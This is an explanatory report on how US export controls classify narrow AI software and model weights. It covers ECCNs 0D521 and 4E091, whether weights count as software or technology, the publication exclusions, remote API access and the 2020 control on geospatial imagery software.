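# Export control classification of narrow AI software and model weights

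## How export controls sort software and technology

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country or reach foreign nationals. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses. Precision machine tools are dual-use, as are cultures of anthrax bacteria, which vaccine makers need. In the United States, the main rules for civilian and dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the Act allows Commerce to maintain a list of controlled items, called the Commerce Control List, and to require licences for exporting them.

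Export controls sort items by description. The exporter compares a product with the written entries on the control list, and a product that matches none of them usually needs no licence. No official examines each new product to judge how dangerous it is, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording of the entries, much of which is older than modern machine learning.

A narrow model is an AI system built for one domain or task. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. The weights then determine what the model produces from any new input. Such models can have both civilian and military uses. A detector for satellite images, for instance, marks every object of one kind, such as a vehicle. Relief agencies are natural customers for it, but an army could also use it to pick targets. A protein design model takes a desired shape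 or function and proposes sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that might have it. Drug companies are natural customers for this model, but a weapons programme could try to use it to alter a toxin.

### The order of questions

A US company that wants to send its detector's weights to a customer abroad can follow the 29 numbered steps in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces the official flow chart that condenses those steps onto one page.

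The company first checks jurisdiction, meaning whether the weights are "subject to the EAR." BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes nearly everything in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world. It also includes some foreign-made items, such as those whose controlled US content exceeds 10 or 25 percent of their value, depending on the destination. The EAR do not cover items that another agency exclusively controls, such as everything on the US Munitions List, which the State Department controls. Published software and information are also excluded, with a few exceptions such as some encryption code.

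Jurisdiction alone does not require a company to get a licence. The company must next classify the weights by finding the entry on the Commerce Control List that describes them. It can do this itself, but a wrong classification does not excuse a missing licence. It can instead ask BIS, which must reply. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* requires the request to propose an entry and justify it from the technical parameters, or to explain which ambiguities prevented this. The developer of an unusual product could easily have to give that explanation. BIS then names an entry or confirms that none applies, but its reply is not a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

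Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are designated EAR99, which BIS describes as a "basket". They remain under BIS's jurisdiction, and BIS can still restrict who receives them and how recipients use them. Published software, by contrast, is not subject to the regulations.

If an entry describes the item, the exporter then checks the reason for control and the destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons, such as national security, missile technology, or chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce Country Chart lists countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell for the destination and reason means that the shipment needs a licence.

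BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* uses an invented entry, 2A000, to show how an exporter works out whether an item needs a licence. The exporter has a $10,000 item that falls under paragraph "a" of the entry. National security and anti-terrorism controls cover the whole entry, while a nuclear nonproliferation control covers only paragraph "b" and so doesn't apply. The row for Chad, the destination, has an X under national security and none under anti-terrorism. That one X means the exporter needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. Licence exceptions are standing permissions that replace an individual licence when the shipment meets set conditions. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, so the item doesn't qualify. A second exception is open to items in the entry, and the exporter checks its conditions next.

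Not every entry uses the chart. Some state their licence requirement in full, typically for all destinations or for all but one.

The last check concerns the customer and the use, and it applies even to items that have passed every earlier check. The EAR contain ten "general prohibitions". Prohibitions one to three depend on the list and the chart. Prohibitions four to ten cover such things as banned recipients, embargoed countries and support for weapons programmes, and they apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, unless the rules provide otherwise. Licence exceptions generally do not override them. If the detector is EAR99 and none of these prohibitions applies, the company can ship it under the label "No License Required".

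The EAR also treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A release can occur through a conversation or an inspection that reveals the technology or source code. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. It refers loosely to a person's "country or countries of nationality", but the regulation counts only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An AI laboratory with foreign staff therefore has a practical reason to care whether the EAR treat its weights as technology, source code or something else.

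### Reading a classification number

Each entry on the list has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Two entries come up often in discussions of AI. 0D521 has covered certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images since January 2020. BIS created 4E091 in January 2025 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS has since told its officials not to enforce the rule that added 4E091. The regulations still referred to the entry in August 2026.

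| Part of the number | 0D521 | 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit: one of ten categories | 0: nuclear materials and miscellaneous | 4: computers |
| Letter: one of five product groups | D: software | E: technology |
| Next two digits: type of control | 52: a range mainly for firearms, spacecraft and related items | 09: the national security range |
| Last digit: sequence number | 1 | 1 |

Every category has the same product groups: A for equipment and components; B for test, inspection and production equipment; C for materials; D for software; and E for technology. The digits after the letter indicate the reason for control, with 000 to 099 for national security, 100 to 199 for missile technology, 200 to 299 for nuclear nonproliferation, and 300 to 399 for chemical and biological weapons. If an entry has several reasons for control, BIS numbers it by the highest-ranking one.

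The bands are only a rough guide, as both AI entries show. The satellite image software is unrelated to firearms but has a number in the 500s because 0D521 belongs to a holding series for items whose permanent place BIS has yet to decide. White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control* gives the reason for control as regional stability, a concern that an export could upset a region's military balance. The entry requires a licence for every destination except Canada. The number 4E091 falls in the national security band, yet the entry's licence requirement is in the part of the EAR that deals with regional stability. Exporters therefore have to check the text of an entry, not just its number, to find the reason for control.

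### "Specially designed" and "required"

The scope of the entries depends largely on two defined terms. Both distinguish items that merely could serve a controlled purpose from items that have a particular connection to it.

Some entries cover software only if it is "specially designed" for some function. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* sets a two-part test for this. An item meets the first part if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the performance level, characteristic or function that the entry controls. Software also meets it if it is for use in or with a listed product. The second part exempts some items that meet the first, such as software developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind. A developer can use this exemption only by proving that intent with documents from the time of development, such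 as marketing plans or contracts.

The definition illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener. A separate entry, 1A007, covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical means. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could wire it to a bomb. But it is not specially designed for detonation, because its range is shorter and its coding simpler than detonation equipment usually requires. A device with longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test. The test depends on the properties an item gained through development, so possible misuse is not enough. According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), exporters should consult the definition only when the paragraph they are reading contains the term "specially designed".

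The term "required" has a similar role for technology, and sometimes for software. Many entries in group E control the technology "required" to develop or produce a listed item. The definition limits this to "only that portion" of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. BIS's definitions give the example of a controlled product that runs at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C together yield a product that reaches 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises it to 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though A, B and C are also needed to make the controlled product.

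"Required" therefore differs from its everyday sense, because indispensable technology can fall outside the definition if it serves the uncontrolled version of the product equally well. Technologies D and E, by contrast, remain required even if other products use them. The test also applies to entries without a numerical threshold. Where an entry controls aircraft "specially designed for a military use", the controlled characteristic is being for military use, and any technology peculiar to making such aircraft is required, however trivial. This matters for biology, where lists tend to name organisms and toxins without giving performance thresholds.

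Both definitions are harder to apply to a model than to a radio. An engineer can identify the component that took a device past 400 MHz, but it is much less clear which of a model's weights, if any, are responsible for a particular capability, because training adjusts the weights together and the same set can support many tasks.

### Where new entries come from

The Commerce Control List grows by two main routes, one domestic and one international. The domestic route that matters most for AI is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which sets up a standing process for several agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and directs Commerce to control them. The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would keep the technology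 from spreading, and the process includes public comment.

BIS opened this process in November 2018 with a notice seeking criteria for identifying emerging technologies. The notice listed 14 categories, and White & Case note that AI was among them. Computer vision appeared under the AI heading and biotechnology had its own heading, so the satellite detector and the protein design model both fell within fields BIS was considering. The notice itself did not control any items. That required a later rule with a specific entry, and the first entry BIS issued on AI, 0D521, was far narrower than the AI category. A control of this kind also makes the item a "critical technology", which gives the US committee that reviews foreign investment wider powers over deals involving the companies that make it.

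Internationally, groups of governments agree on common control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, and the Australia Group covers items useful in chemical and biological weapons. Neither group issues licences or makes binding law. Each member adds the agreed items to its own national list and decides on its own exports. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) records a typical small change. In an entry on equipment for disposing of improvised bombs, BIS dropped its own definition of one term because the Wassenaar text now supplied one. The EAR list 42 countries as participants in the Australia Group, which do not include China or Russia.

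Agreement matters because a control by one country alone is easy to get around. If the United States restricts a product that a German or Japanese firm also makes, the buyer goes to that firm, and the main result is a lost American sale. Software makes the problem worse, since a single copy released anywhere can supply everyone. Section 1758 therefore has the State Department propose newly identified technologies to the international groups. Those groups move slowly, though, and Wassenaar, which includes Russia, acts only by consensus. In 2024 BIS worked around this for a set of advanced items by imposing worldwide licence requirements on its own authority, with an exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Both AI entries also began as decisions by the United States alone.

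An exporter of the satellite detector would probably start with Category 4, Category 6, which covers lasers and sensors, or the miscellaneous part of Category 0. For the protein design model, the obvious place to look is the entries numbered in the 300s in Category 1, which includes microorganisms and toxins. To find which entry, if any, describes each item, the exporter first needs to decide whether to read the software entries (group D) or the technology entries (group E). There is no simple answer in US practice, because BIS placed a program that trains image detectors in group D and the weights of large models in group E.

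## Whether a trained model counts as software or technology

The EAR define an "item" as "commodities, software, and technology". Commodities are physical goods, so the regulations cover the parts of an AI system only if those parts count as software or technology. Under BIS's rules on scope, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR.

BIS defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that a computer can execute, either directly or after conversion, as when a compiler turns source code into object code. Technology is "information necessary for" developing, producing, using, operating or maintaining an item, among other activities. For example, a spreadsheet application is software, while the engineering notes needed to build it are technology.

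### Code and training data

Code is easy to classify. The developer of a satellite detector writes architecture code, which lays out the calculations the model performs on an image, and training code, which adjusts the weights. Both are sequences of instructions and therefore software. A document describing the same architecture would be technology, because an engineer could use it to develop the software. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created 4E091, BIS observed that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. It therefore placed its control on the weights.

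The classification of training data is less clear. A collection of satellite images with the vehicles marked contains no instructions, so it is not software. It is technology only if someone needs it to make or operate an item. The detector trained on it is an item, since it is software, and nobody could develop it without marked images, so there is a reasonable case for calling the collection technology. BIS's rule on publication also lists a "computer-readable dataset" and "imagery" among the things an author might submit to a journal, which suggests that BIS thinks data can count as technology. Even so, the images would be EAR99 unless some entry controlled the technology for developing that kind of detector. Other data is technology whether or not anyone trains a model on it. For example, engineers could use test records from a missile guidance programme to develop the next version.

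### The case for each class

The simplest argument for treating weights as technology relies on a note to the definition that lists the forms technology can take, including "blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, diagrams, models, formulae, tables". A weight file is a set of tables of numbers and is commonly called a model. But information in any of these forms must still be necessary for making or operating an item, so a table of football results does not qualify. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996, which it says was well before AI models existed. Neural networks did exist by then, but next to blueprints and diagrams the word more naturally means a scale model or a design model.

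A better argument that weights are technology starts from the architecture code. That code is software, and so an item, but its output is largely meaningless until training has set the weights. The weights are therefore information necessary for operating the software. People don't read weights as an engineer reads a manual, but the EAR don't require a human reader. Their list of forms that technology can take includes computer-aided design files, which often go straight into a machine.

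Someone could also argue that the weights are necessary for making something outside the computer, such as a toxin, but they would have to name the item. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department did not name one in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which imposed a licence requirement on two of the company's models. The firm also writes that the EAR use "required" where the statute has "necessary", but the EAR definition of technology also says "necessary". "Required" appears in the notes and entries that specify which technology BIS controls. Weights can therefore meet the broad definition of technology without meeting the narrower test for controlled technology.

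The argument for classifying a trained model as software is that its weights are part of a program. BIS wrote in the preamble to the 2025 rule that "AI models are software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". The weights are the constants in those operations, and ordinary programs contain constants too. A tax program includes a table of rates, and an exporter would classify the program as a whole without asking whether the table was technology. By the same reasoning, a detector that ships as a finished application with its weights inside is software.

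Classification becomes difficult when the developer sends only the weights. A bare weight file contains no instructions and cannot run, so it is hard to call it a program. Some file formats also store the list of operations, and a file of that kind is much closer to the definition. The wording therefore suggests that a model's legal class depends on its file format, although that would be an odd result.

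Weights also fit poorly into the definitions of source code and object code. Source code is "a convenient expression of one or more processes", and millions of unlabelled decimals do not express a process conveniently. Object code comes from compiling source code. Training resembles compiling in that a machine produces an unreadable file from material people prepared, but it uses no compiler, and no source code corresponds to the finished weights.

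### What BIS chose in 2025

BIS put the weights in group E. Entry 4E091 covers the "parameters" of certain models and defines them as "any value learned during training". BIS headed the relevant part of its preamble "AI Model Weights Technology Controls", and the entry refers to the "technology" it specifies. The same document therefore describes AI models as software programs and their weights as technology. The two descriptions are compatible if the model is the whole program and the weights are information it needs to work, but BIS did not give this or any other reason for its choice. The definition of "model weights" that it added to the EAR only refers the reader to 4E091.

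The choice is also weak evidence about other models, because BIS named the parameters directly in the entry and so never had to show that weights in general meet the definition of technology. The developer of a detector or a protein design model has no such entry and must apply the general definitions or ask BIS for a classification.

The answer has several consequences.

| | Technology | Source code | Object code |
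|---|---|---|---|
| Group on the Commerce Control List | E | D | D |
| Typical test in an entry | "Required" to develop or produce a listed item | Performs a listed function, or "specially designed" for a listed purpose | Same as source code |
| Release to a foreign employee in the United States | An export | An export | Not an export |
| Foreign product with a small share of controlled US content | Outside the EAR after a one-time report to BIS | Outside the EAR with no report | Outside the EAR with no report |

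The software and technology entries apply different tests, and the difference could decide whether BIS controls a narrow model at all. For example, the main software entry for encryption, 5D002, covers software "performing or simulating the functions of" certain listed equipment, including code-breaking equipment. If a model trained to defeat encryption counts as software, the exporter only has to consider what it does. The matching technology entry, 5E002, covers technology for the development, production or use of the listed products. An exporter who treats the weights as technology has to identify a listed product and show how the weights relate to it, which is a less direct test and could give a different result.

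The deemed export rule probably matters more to an AI laboratory day to day, because it covers technology but not object code. When BIS wrote 4E091, it exempted deemed exports to people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories. The exemption would be unnecessary if handing over weights could not be a deemed export, which fits BIS's decision to treat weights as technology. The exemption would not cover a narrow model that fell under some other technology entry.

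The last row of the table concerns foreign developers who build on American work. There is no obvious way to calculate the share of controlled US content when a foreign company has trained US weights further and changed every number in the file.

### Published weights and fundamental research

The choice between software and technology matters much less once a developer has published the weights, because the exclusion for published material covers both. BIS's scope rules treat unclassified technology or software as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is offering it through a paid subscription that anyone can buy. BIS accepted in the 2025 rule that weights can be published in this sense, since it excluded published weights from 4E091.

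A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that arise from such research are not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a paper for the sponsor's confidential information, or if publication is briefly delayed to protect patent rights. It does not cover controlled material that others give the researchers, unless that material is itself published.

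Suppose a university group trains a protein model on public sequence databases and plans to release everything. The sequences are already published, so they are outside the EAR. During the project, the code and weights count as results of fundamental research, so the group can share them with a foreign doctoral student without determining whether they are technology or object code. When the group posts the weights for anyone to download and pass on, they count as published, and BIS's publication rule does not require an official to approve the release. The EAR then do not restrict their export to any country, though other agencies' rules, such as Treasury sanctions, may still apply.

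How the group releases the weights can change the result. If it makes each user promise not to redistribute them, it has restricted their further dissemination, and they probably do not count as published. A form that lets the group turn applicants away creates a similar problem. The effect of a ban on commercial use is less clear, because it limits what people may do with the weights without stopping them from passing copies on. A group worried about misuse might well adopt some of these restrictions, which could bring the weights back under the EAR.

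The group might also release a model trained without virus sequences and keep the full version private. Once it decides to restrict the full version, BIS treats those weights as subject to the EAR if they are otherwise within its scope. A company that trains the public weights further on its own confidential data is in a similar position, because the new weights are not published. In both cases the weights are EAR99 unless an entry describes them, so being subject to the EAR often has little immediate effect.

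The EAR also regulate some activities of US persons, including certain support for biological weapons programmes. This control applies regardless of the status of the model they use, even if the model has been published.

BIS has written two exceptions to the publication rule. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Certain files for making firearms also remain subject to the EAR when posted online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. In both cases BIS was concerned with what a machine could do with the file. It has not made a similar exception for model weights.

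### The encryption cases

The encryption exception led to the main US court cases on whether export rules can restrict the publication of code. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by giving officials almost unlimited discretion to stop that expression in advance.

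The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion later that year when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules on published encryption source code in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although its reasoning remains influential.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The government told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export it in electronic form. The EAR still cover encryption source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and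 restricts no more speech than it needs to. The court did not decide whether the controls were lawful, and sent the case back for reconsideration under rules that had since been relaxed.

*Junger* therefore settles, at least in the Sixth Circuit, that source code can be protected speech. Neither court decided whether object code is, and neither had reason to consider model weights. The comparison between weights and source code is weak, because both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and nobody can read a weight file that way. But researchers do exchange weights and study them to learn how models work, so a court could find some expression in publishing them.

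BIS's choice of group E could make it harder for the government to argue that it is regulating a tool, because group E covers technology, which the EAR define as information. For encryption software, that argument is supported by a note in the entry, which explains that BIS controls the software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". The government could still make the argument about weights, because a court would look at what the control does as well as at its label.

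Both plaintiffs wanted to publish, and a control on weights that a company keeps secret does not raise the same free speech problem. These cases are therefore mainly relevant to a future rule that would stop developers from posting weights online.

### Answering queries from abroad

Many users never receive the weights. They send queries to the developer's server, which returns answers, often through an application programming interface (API) that lets their own software send the queries automatically. If a protein design model's weights are subject to the EAR, copying them to a laboratory abroad is clearly an export, but it is much less clear that answering the laboratory's queries is also an export.

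For years, BIS's guidance was that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export so long as the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely relied on. All three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. This reading fits the deemed export rule, since a foreign user who asks a detector to find vehicles sees the marked image and learns almost nothing about the model's weights.

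If a model produced unpublished instructions that met the "required" test for making a listed item, sending them abroad would be an export of that technology, however the weights were classified. This would apply only to that answer, not to access to the model in general.

BIS took a similar view of rented computing power. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) reports that in 2023 BIS said it was concerned that China could rent the computing power it was not allowed to buy, and was still considering how to respond. The article reasonably takes this to mean that the chip rules of the time did not cover rentals. In the 2025 rule, BIS addressed part of the problem by warning cloud companies that if they helped train a model covered by 4E091 for certain foreign-owned customers, the finished weights would probably leave the country without a licence. The export in that case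 was the transfer of the weights. BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on API access, which it presented as a way for people abroad to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed secure.

The Commerce Department took the opposite position in the June 2026 letter. According to Mayer Brown, the letter treats API access as a "release" that needs a licence. The firm calls this novel and warns that the reasoning could extend to many other cloud products. It also offers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned about what these particular models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models generally. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its statutory powers. The older position seems closer to the text of the regulations, because querying a model does not normally reveal its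 weights or source code.

Congress has considered settling the matter with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed of any planned rules but would not need their approval.

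H.R. 2683 would give Commerce the power to require a licence for foreign entities to access items remotely, but the requirement would not apply until Commerce imposed it. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) overstates the bill's immediate effect by describing it as prohibiting foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items without a licence. The bill is also broader than the summary suggests, because it is not limited to items on the control list. Commerce could use it to restrict access to a hosted detector that was only EAR99.

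The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's page on the *Remote Access Security Act*. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as pending before the Senate Banking Committee. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce needs new authority to regulate remote access. This gives the older reading only weak support, because a bill that has passed only one chamber does not change the law, and legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers an agency already has.

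## The 2020 control on software for analysing geospatial imagery

ECCN 0D521, BIS's first control on a kind of AI software, covered certain programs that train detectors for satellite and aerial images. It lapsed in January 2023, three years after BIS introduced it, although the entry still appears in the regulations. Even while in force, it applied to few products because its text specified in detail how the software had to work.

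### The holding series

0D521 belongs to the 0Y521 series, which BIS created in April 2012 for items that no other entry describes but that seem to need a control quickly. The Y stands for the product group's letter, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), the 5 shows that only the United States applies the control, and the 21 refers to Category XXI of the US Munitions List, which gives the State Department a similar power.

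The Commerce Department can add an item to the series only if the Defense and State Departments agree, along with other agencies where appropriate. They must conclude that the item gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. According to Akin Gump, candidates generally come from companies' own requests for an official classification. Officials handling a request may find that the product is new, that the State Department has no jurisdiction over it and that the Commerce Control List does not restrict it enough. They can then use the series to restrict it at once and work out a permanent entry later.

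An entry in the series lasts one year. Before the year ends, BIS can move the item to a permanent ECCN or extend the entry. If it does neither, the item becomes EAR99. BIS can extend the entry twice, by a year each time, provided the US government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. BIS can extend it beyond three years only if the Under Secretary who heads BIS determines that an extension serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish that determination. According to Akin Gump, these limits are meant to stop controls that only the United States applies from remaining in place for years.

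BIS had rarely used the series. Before 2020 its table contained a single item, an epoxy that hides sensitive components from X-ray and terahertz imaging.

The licence terms are the same for the whole series. Under BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the rule that created 0D521, exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, so a sale to Britain's mapping agency required an application just as a sale to China did. Officials decided applications case by case. The only licence exception covered exports made by or sent to a US government department or agency.

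The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and the deemed export rule applied to the source code from then on. Akin Gump point out that the deemed export rule covered even a foreign engineer who had written the code. *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach* (Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison, 2020) explains that the regional stability control also required a review of any foreign investor seeking control of the software's developer.

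### The text and how the software works

The entry covers geospatial imagery software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, so that the network can automate the analysis of "geospatial imagery and point clouds". The software must also do all of the following:

1. Provide a "graphical user interface" in which the user can point out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and so "extract positive and negative samples" of the object of interest.
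2. Reduce variation between pixels through "scale, color, and rotational normalization" of the positive samples.
3. Train a deep convolutional neural network on both kinds of sample to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find objects in geospatial imagery by matching their "rotational pattern" with that of the positive samples.

To build a truck detector, for example, an analyst draws boxes around the trucks in a satellite image shown in the labelling interface, and each box becomes a positive sample. Boxes around sheds, shipping containers and empty road become negative samples, which are used to train the network to reject such things. The software must also handle point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates. They usually come from laser scanners and record the shape of a surface rather than its colour.

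The trucks in these samples differ in ways that don't help identify them as trucks. Some images are sharper, so a truck covers more pixels. Haze and low sun change the colours, and the trucks face in every direction. Normalisation reduces these differences by resizing the samples until all the trucks are about the same length in pixels, adjusting the colours to a common range and turning every truck to face the same way.

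A convolutional network then learns from the samples. It works by sliding small filters across the image. A typical filter is a grid of nine weights, *w*₁ to *w*₉, which the network multiplies by the nine pixels beneath it and adds up:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

If each row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, the sum is large where dark pixels on the left meet bright pixels on the right, so the filter finds vertical edges. Later layers apply filters to these results and respond to corners, then to larger shapes such as a cab or a trailer. "Deep" means the network has many layers, although the entry gives no minimum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is high for the positive samples and low for the negative ones.

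Because the same filter passes over the whole image, the network can recognise a truck anywhere in it. Rotation is harder to handle. The filter that finds vertical edges gives exactly zero on a horizontal edge, so a network trained only on trucks facing north may miss one facing east. This matters more in images taken from above than in those taken from the ground, where trucks are nearly always upright.

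The last condition seems to address this problem. The software could, for example, rotate each part of a new image through a series of angles and run the network at each one until a truck lines up with the normalised samples. That is a plausible meaning of "matching the rotational pattern", but the phrase has no standard technical meaning and BIS did not define it.

Developers often handle rotation differently, by adding copies of each sample at random angles so that the network learns to recognise a truck facing any direction. This technique, called augmentation, increases the variation between samples, whereas the entry covers only software that reduces it. A suite that handled rotation only through augmentation therefore had a good argument that it fell outside the control.

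The conditions are so specific that they may describe one existing product. That would fit Akin Gump's account of how items usually enter the series, and the table allows BIS to identify an item by model number. But BIS did not name a product or explain which security problem required the control.

### Four products compared with the text

The table applies the conditions to four hypothetical products for satellite images. The two that train convolutional networks normalise their samples and search for objects at different angles.

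| | Complete labelling and training suite | Detector's weights alone | Command-line training tool | Suite for training a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially designed to train a deep convolutional network | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Labelling interface | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Normalises positive samples | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Trains a deep convolutional network | Yes | No | Yes | No |
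| Uses that network to match rotational patterns | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Within 0D521 | Yes | No | No | No |

The complete suite needed a licence if its developer had built it for satellite analysts. A more general product might not have needed one, because the control covered only "specially designed" software. The exemption for general-purpose development could apply if a company had built its suite to train detectors on any images, from medical scans to factory parts, and had documents from the time to prove it.

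Lawyers disagreed about how much protection those words gave. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) warned that the term can sometimes capture software "capable merely of use in or with" these networks. Flicker and colleagues thought it left out software that could perform the task but had not been developed for it. Their reading fits this entry better, because the part of the definition about use "in or with" something applies to listed products, and a convolutional network was not one. Under either reading, the software also had to meet the four conditions.

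The entry refers to "geospatial imagery and point clouds", so read literally it does not cover a suite that handles photographs but not point clouds. Akin Gump paraphrased the text with "or" instead of "and", which would make the control considerably wider. A cautious exporter would have asked BIS before relying on the literal reading.

The classification of the detector's weights depends on the words "for training", because a finished detector has already been trained. Its weight file also has no interface and performs no normalisation. Whether weights count as software or technology makes no difference here, because BIS left the matching technology entry, 0E521, empty.

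Another entry could still have applied to the weights, as Braverman and Wong noted of imagery software generally in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* (2020). The most likely place for one is Category 6, on sensors, where the US list largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). The Wassenaar line for other software relating to optical sensors reads "None", so the weights were most likely EAR99.

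As a result, a company needed a licence to send a foreign army the tool for making truck detectors, but 0D521 did not require one for a finished truck detector. BIS did not explain this choice. One possible reason is that a finished detector finds only the objects its developer chose, while the tool lets customers make detectors for anything they can label. But the finished detector is more useful to an army that only wants to find trucks.

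The command-line tool does everything except labelling. It reads the positions of the trucks from a file, which the customer can prepare in another program. It does not meet the control's criteria because it lacks a "graphical user interface", even though the interface adds convenience and has little to do with how well the network detects anything. But a developer could not safely have removed the interface and sold it to the same customer as a separate program. The EAR define software as one or more programs, so BIS could have treated the two as a single item.

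Whether the entry covers the transformer suite depends on the word "convolutional". A transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates how relevant each patch is to every other patch, instead of sliding filters across the image as a convolutional network does. Transformers became common in image analysis only after BIS wrote the rule. A suite that trains one can fall outside the entry even if it has the same interface, customers and accuracy as a controlled suite. Hybrid models, which pass the output of convolutional layers to a transformer, are harder to classify because the entry does not specify how much of a network must be convolutional. A trained transformer exported without the suite is easier to classify as outside the entry, because it is also not "for training".

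Other controls on automatic detection do not depend on the technique. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list has an entry for software specially designed for "automatically detecting, classifying and determining the location of divers or swimmers". The software must process data from certain listed sonar systems in real time, but it could use a convolutional network, a transformer or no machine learning at all. This suggests that a narrow model for sonar data is more likely to match a list entry than one for satellite images.

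### Undefined terms and public comments

BIS invited comments until 6 March 2020, although the rules for the series did not require it to. Akin Gump advised companies to concentrate on definitions, because general arguments against controlling AI were unlikely to succeed.

Their main example was "geospatial", which the EAR do not define. Some readers might limit it to images and laser scans from satellites and surveillance aircraft. Others might include any data tied to a location, such as laser scans from cars, images for monitoring crops, footage from rooftop security cameras or panoramic phone video with GPS data. Braverman and Wong took a broad view and told clients that the rule covered some software for autonomous vehicles.

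Akin Gump also asked what "rotational patterns" meant. If the phrase only requires software to compare images of an object from different angles, most image recognition software may do this, and the condition would then exclude very little.

SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, filed a comment that raised similar points. SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* lists four undefined terms: "geospatial imagery", "deep convolutional neural network", "rotational normalization" and "rotational pattern". SPIE thought BIS probably meant to control only the analysis of aerial images, but worried that future officials might read the text more broadly. It also expected BIS to receive a large number of classification requests because of the unclear wording.

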